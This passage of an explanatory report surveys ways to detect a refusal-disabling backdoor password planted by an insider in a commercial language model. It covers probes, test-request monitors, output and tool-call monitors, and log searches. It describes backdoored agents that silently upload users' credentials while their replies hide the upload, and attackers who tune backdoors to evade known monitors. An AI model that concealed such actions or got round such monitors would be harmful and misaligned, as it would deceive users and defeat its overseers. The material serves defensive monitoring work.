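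In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested all three on backdoors that switch off refusals, as the engineer's phrase does. They set each method to flag 5% of inputs without a trigger, then measured how many inputs with a trigger it caught. They also tested their own method, which adds a known harmful request to the input.

| Method | Caught, backdoors from fine-tuning | Caught, backdoors from human feedback |
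|---|---|---|
| Finding unnatural words (ONION) | 46–49% | 48–62% |
| Deleting words | 26–37% | 20–30% |
| Translating into German and back | 38–49% | 31–76% |
| Adding a known harmful request | 100% | 100% |

Each range gives the averages for two sets of harmful requests. ONION caught a trigger made of jumbled symbols at least 96% of the time, but caught the trigger "SUDO" at most 4% of the time.

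Some triggers look ordinary. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) considers one that consists of file paths containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's machines. A filter that flagged these paths would also flag a lot of legitimate work. But an engineer who wants private access needs a phrase that hardly anyone else types, so a path like this, or a date, would be a poor choice. A monitor could therefore treat rare phrases as a reason to look more closely, though customers often type rare things too, such as surnames, error messages and spelling mistakes.

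### Reading the model's internal activity

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) is the best-known attempt to catch a backdoor by reading a model's internal activations. It used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including those that wrote insecure code when they saw a date trigger. The researchers wanted a probe that would detect this behavior before the model wrote anything, and they built it without using the trigger or any insecure code.

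Their first probe needed only two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one ended with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers recorded the activity in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

*v* = activity after "no" − activity after "yes".

To check a new prompt *x*, they recorded the activity at its last token and calculated

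score(*x*) = activity(*x*) · *v*,

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A high score means that the activity resembles the "no" text more than the "yes" text, and the probe treats that as a warning.

Anthropic reported the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that will cause bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe 100%. The two-text probe scored 99.3%. Probes built from other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99%, as did one built from 50 questions written by Claude. The approach worked on every sleeper agent the team tried, across different original models, triggers, training methods and kinds of bad behaviour.

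These results looked suspiciously good, so the researchers tested whether they were real. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it, as expected. Probes built from questions without a clear answer were generally much worse, but those built from questions that were unrelated to danger and had an obviously true answer scored up to 98.7%. Random directions scored poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

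The researchers' explanation is that the backdoor left an unusually strong signal, which many crude methods would have found. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions differed most according to whether it was about to write insecure code. The signal hardly appeared when the trigger accompanied a question that wasn't about coding, so it seems to have tracked the coming behaviour and not just the year in the trigger. Anthropic cautioned that the signal's strength might come from how its researchers had inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not show it.

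Later work shares this caution. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 conference paper, suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simple. This concern applies fully to the engineer's backdoor, because a backdoor in a large commercial model might produce a much weaker signal. The LessWrong post *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* refers to a paper claiming that simple probes don't generalize to unintended deception. That matters less here, because the engineer's backdoor is as deliberate as the ones in the experiment.

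It's less clear that a probe for danger would detect a helpful-only password. The sleeper agents did harmful things that nobody had asked for, while a model given the engineer's phrase does what it is asked. In some backdoored models, the trigger made a harmful request look more like a harmless one internally, which might lower the probe's score. A company could instead plant its own passwords in a copy of the model and train a probe on the copy's internal activity when they are used. Iwahana and colleagues found that very different triggers for helpful-only behaviour shifted the model's activity in similar directions, so a probe trained on known passwords might detect an unknown one. However, they used this similarity to remove backdoors and did not test whether it could reveal when one was being used.

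Even a probe that scores 99.3% could raise many false alarms on a busy service. It could get that score by ranking 0.7% of harmless prompts above every dangerous one and the rest below. Any threshold low enough to catch a dangerous prompt would then flag at least 70,000 of every ten million harmless ones.

### Adding a request the model should refuse

Yi and colleagues' own method checks directly whether the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The company chooses a test request, which is a harmful request that its model always refuses. (The paper's title calls this a "probe", a word that can also mean a classifier that reads internal activity.) When a customer sends a message, the monitor puts the test request in front of it and sends both to the model as a separate, hidden query. The model should still refuse if the message is innocent, but will probably start to comply if the message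 contains the engineer's phrase.

The monitor first sends the test request by itself ten times and keeps the first ten tokens of each answer. It does this once and stores the results. For each customer message *x*, it then collects ten more openings with the message attached. A small language model turns every opening into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the monitor calculates

*D*(*x*) = the smallest average difference between the two sets of openings, over all ways of pairing them up.

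It flags the message if *D*(*x*) is above a threshold. The openings are enough because a model that refuses usually does so immediately. Yi and colleagues choose the test request that gets the most consistent answers from a pool of ten, because a trigger has less effect on a request that the model sometimes answers anyway.

This method suits a helpful-only password unusually well. Many older defences assume that a trigger always produces the same output, but the engineer's phrase could produce a different answer every time. However, the answers it prevents are all refusals, so the monitor works without information about the phrase or the engineer's goal. The password is valuable because it works on every subject, which also makes it easier to detect. A password that unlocked only one narrow subject might escape detection if the test request were about another.

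The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-turbo and the five models from the 2024 contest to find planted strings. The method caught every input with a trigger when the researchers allowed 5% false alarms. A company using it would have to set the threshold without any examples of the trigger. When Yi and colleagues set it automatically, using 100 harmless conversations, the monitor caught 99–100% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5–8% of harmless ones. The monitor did somewhat worse when the trigger was a sentence structure. Its AUROC was 93.7%, rising to 96.5% with three test requests.

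Each result comes from about 100 triggered inputs, so a monitor that caught all of them could still miss up to 3% of triggered inputs in general. The tests also used only about 100 harmless conversations, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

The monitor took about 0.9 seconds per message on a model with only 8 billion weights. At that speed, checking ten million messages a day would take more than 100 copies of the researchers' equipment running around the clock. A company could run the check before showing the answer, which would add a delay, or afterwards, which would let the engineer read the answer first.

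### Reading the answers

An output filter has the simplest task of all these monitors because it doesn't need to determine why the model complied. If a company already blocks instructions for making a nerve agent, its filter will block them whether the customer used a secret phrase, a jailbreak or neither. The engineer's payload is also the kind of text that such filters are built to detect. But if the filter covers only the most dangerous subjects, the engineer can still get help with everything else the model normally refuses.

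Other payloads are much harder to recognise in the answer. Anthropic published two versions of a function written by a sleeper agent, one secure and one not. They were nearly identical, and noticing the flaw required knowing a particular way to attack databases. A filter that compares the answer with the customer's request might also miss the flaw, because the insecure function did what the customer had asked for.

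An agent's replies may not reveal that its backdoor has activated. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that completed ordinary computing tasks correctly but, once the system date reached 2026, also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger, and at the standard setting none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. An unmodified model with the same upload in its history mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The training didn't specifically target concealment, but the example replies didn't mention the upload, and the agents learned to write similar ones.

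### Watching what an agent does

Anyone who looked at the agent's actions could still easily see the upload. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands that the surrounding software carries out, so a monitor can check each command before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues first used a tiny classifier to label each command safe, warning or critical, which took about four milliseconds. A general-purpose language model then read the conversation around the critical commands and judged whether the user's request justified them.

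| Monitor | Uploads caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With a judge of 2 billion weights | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With a judge of 0.8 billion weights | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |

The classifier's training data did not include the upload command. The classifier checked for commands that are dangerous in general, so it needed no information about the trigger and would have been just as useful if a malicious web page had tricked the agent. The smallest judge made detection slightly worse by approving two uploads the classifier had flagged.

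Every upload was the same command in a different conversation. As Pallakonda and colleagues point out, the 100% score therefore measures how consistently the monitor caught one payload, not how many different payloads it could catch. A subtler action, such as adding one weak line to a long program, might look justified by the request. False alarms would also accumulate over a task. If an agent ran 50 legitimate commands in a task and each had an independent 1.73% chance of being flagged, 58% of such tasks would raise at least one false alarm.

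When an agent's command starts a program, opens a file or contacts another machine, ordinary security software can log the event, whatever the agent later writes about it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and altered models can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer. Microsoft's security teams now treat coding agents as a route for this sort of attack.

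A company can also limit the damage from anything the monitor misses. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents in isolated test environments, and concluded that only the agent's permissions limit the harm it can do. Those permissions are often the same as the user's. They recommend sandboxing, which means running the agent where it can't reach anything else, and giving it only the tools its task requires. They also recommend that companies test a model inside the software that will run it, since a backdoor may be harmless in a chat window but serious once the model can execute commands.

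Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) gives similar advice for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. It recommends a separate computer or virtual machine, an account with few privileges, non-sensitive data, continuous monitoring and a plan for rebuilding the system. Under those rules, the upload in *SilentCall* would have sent the attacker credentials with very little access. If the agent's machine could contact only approved addresses, the upload would have failed.

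Narrow permissions do nothing about an engineer who wants only text, such as a dangerous recipe from a chatbot.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose that a company handles ten million conversations a day, and that the engineer logs in during one of them. The company has a monitor that never misses a login and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations, far better than the 5–8% that Yi and colleagues measured. It will still raise about 10,000 false alarms that day. The chance that any particular alarm is the engineer is

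1 ÷ (1 + 0.001 × 9,999,999) ≈ 0.01%.

If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, the company needs more than 40 people working eight hours a day to find one login, assuming they recognise it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be half a million alarms, and the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers.

The company could still stop the login without investigating every alarm. Whenever the monitor raises one, the company could have the model decline to answer or pass the request to a different model. The engineer would not regain access, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would inconvenience one innocent customer in 1,000, which many companies would accept. Customers would soon leave if the rate were 5%, or one in 20. Automatic blocking makes the base-rate problem much less serious, but the company could block the engineer for years without learning that its model contained a backdoor.

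To find the backdoor, the company could run a fast monitor on every conversation and use the test request only on the 10,000 it flags. The test requests would then take about two and a half hours of computing on the researchers' equipment instead of more than 100 days. If this second check had a 5% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, 500 false alarms would remain, which two or three reviewers could handle. The judge in *SilentCall* achieved a similar reduction in practice, removing about nine in ten of the classifier's false alarms.

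However, requiring two monitors to agree means missing more logins. If each catches 90% of logins independently, together they catch only 81%. They are also likely to make some of the same mistakes, because the same strange conversations will tend to set off both. Jailbreaks are the clearest example. Yi and colleagues found that their method caught between 55% and 96% of inputs containing three common kinds of jailbreak, because a jailbreak also makes the model stop refusing. A company would be glad to know about those, but the engineer's login would be hard to find among them.

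A reviewer could tell a backdoor from an ordinary jailbreak by cutting a flagged message down to the shortest part that still stops the model from refusing. If what remains is a short phrase that makes the company's current model obey any request but has no effect on an older version the engineer never touched, a backdoor is a likely explanation. A jailbreak that exploits a general weakness would more often work on both versions.

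### Searching the logs later

Live monitoring has to reach a decision in a second or two, while someone reviewing stored conversations can take weeks and look for repeated alarms across an account's whole history. If a harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of causing an alarm, a customer who has 20 such conversations has about a 2% chance of causing at least one alarm, but only about a 0.02% chance of causing two or more. An engineer who used the backdoor 20 times could cause 20 alarms. Real alarms would be spread less evenly among harmless customers than this calculation assumes, since someone who studies computer viruses for a living might cause one every day.

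Logs become far more useful once the company has a suspect phrase, which might come from a scan of the weights, the training data or a colleague's memory. The company could then search the logs for that exact phrase to learn which accounts had used it, when, and how the model had responded. It would also learn if nobody had used the phrase, which it couldn't establish afterwards with a live monitor. This search avoids the base-rate problem because a well-chosen phrase will hardly ever appear by chance.

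Security teams call this kind of retrospective search "hunting", and Microsoft's advice about OpenClaw includes guidance on it. For an agent, the logs need to contain the commands as well as the conversation, because the agents in *SilentCall* did not mention the upload in their replies. The logs should also record the exact version of the model that answered, so investigators can rerun a suspicious conversation on the same weights.

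The company can search only the conversations it has kept. Privacy law or a customer contract may require it to delete them after a few weeks, and the engineer may wait longer than that after leaving before logging in. The company could store a hash of each short run of words in a message, rather than the message itself, and compare these with the hash of any phrase it later suspects. This would show that somebody had used the phrase, but not what they had asked for. It might still raise privacy concerns, because anyone with the hashes could check whether a particular phrase had appeared.

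### One use, an informed insider and a compromised monitor

An engineer who wants one dangerous document may need only a single login, and a monitor that raises the alarm an hour later is too late because nobody can take the text back. This is a good reason to run checks before the answer appears, which probes and test requests both allow. The problem is less serious when the engineer wants lasting help, such as a research assistant without safeguards. Someone who logs in every day for a year has to get past the monitor 365 times. If each login had an independent 1% chance of being caught, the monitor would be 97% likely to catch at least one.

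The engineer may also know exactly how the monitors work. Yi and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the precise test request and had prepared the backdoor for it, and their detection method's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 42.6%, worse than guessing. They respond that a company can keep the test request secret and change it at random. This defense is weaker against an employee than against an outsider, since an employee might see the whole list of possible requests, but the company can write new ones as soon as the engineer leaves. In another experiment, making the backdoor harder for the method to detect also made it much less likely to work.

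Someone who can tamper with a model's training may also be able to compromise a monitor trained in the same pipeline. The usual defense is to build the monitor independently, from different original weights and data, and to have it maintained by people who had no part in training the main model. The monitor need not be as capable as the model it watches. In *SilentCall*, a classifier with 66 million weights caught every upload, and a freely available judge came within about one percentage point of GPT-5-nano's false-alarm rate. A company could therefore use another developer's model as the judge, or pay an outside firm to run one, though it would have to trust that supplier with its customers' conversations.

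Some monitors are easier to make independent than others. A separate model can read answers and commands without relying on the suspect model. A probe reads the suspect model's internal activity, and a test request depends on how that model responds, so tampering with the model could affect either method even if someone else built the monitor. This favours checking outputs and actions when the insider may have controlled much of the training, even though the other methods have done well in experiments.

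An independent monitor also needs independent management. If the engineer's former manager can exempt an account from monitoring or delete the logs, it makes little difference who trained the classifier. As with the training records, sending copies of the logs to an outside auditor would make such tampering harder to hide.
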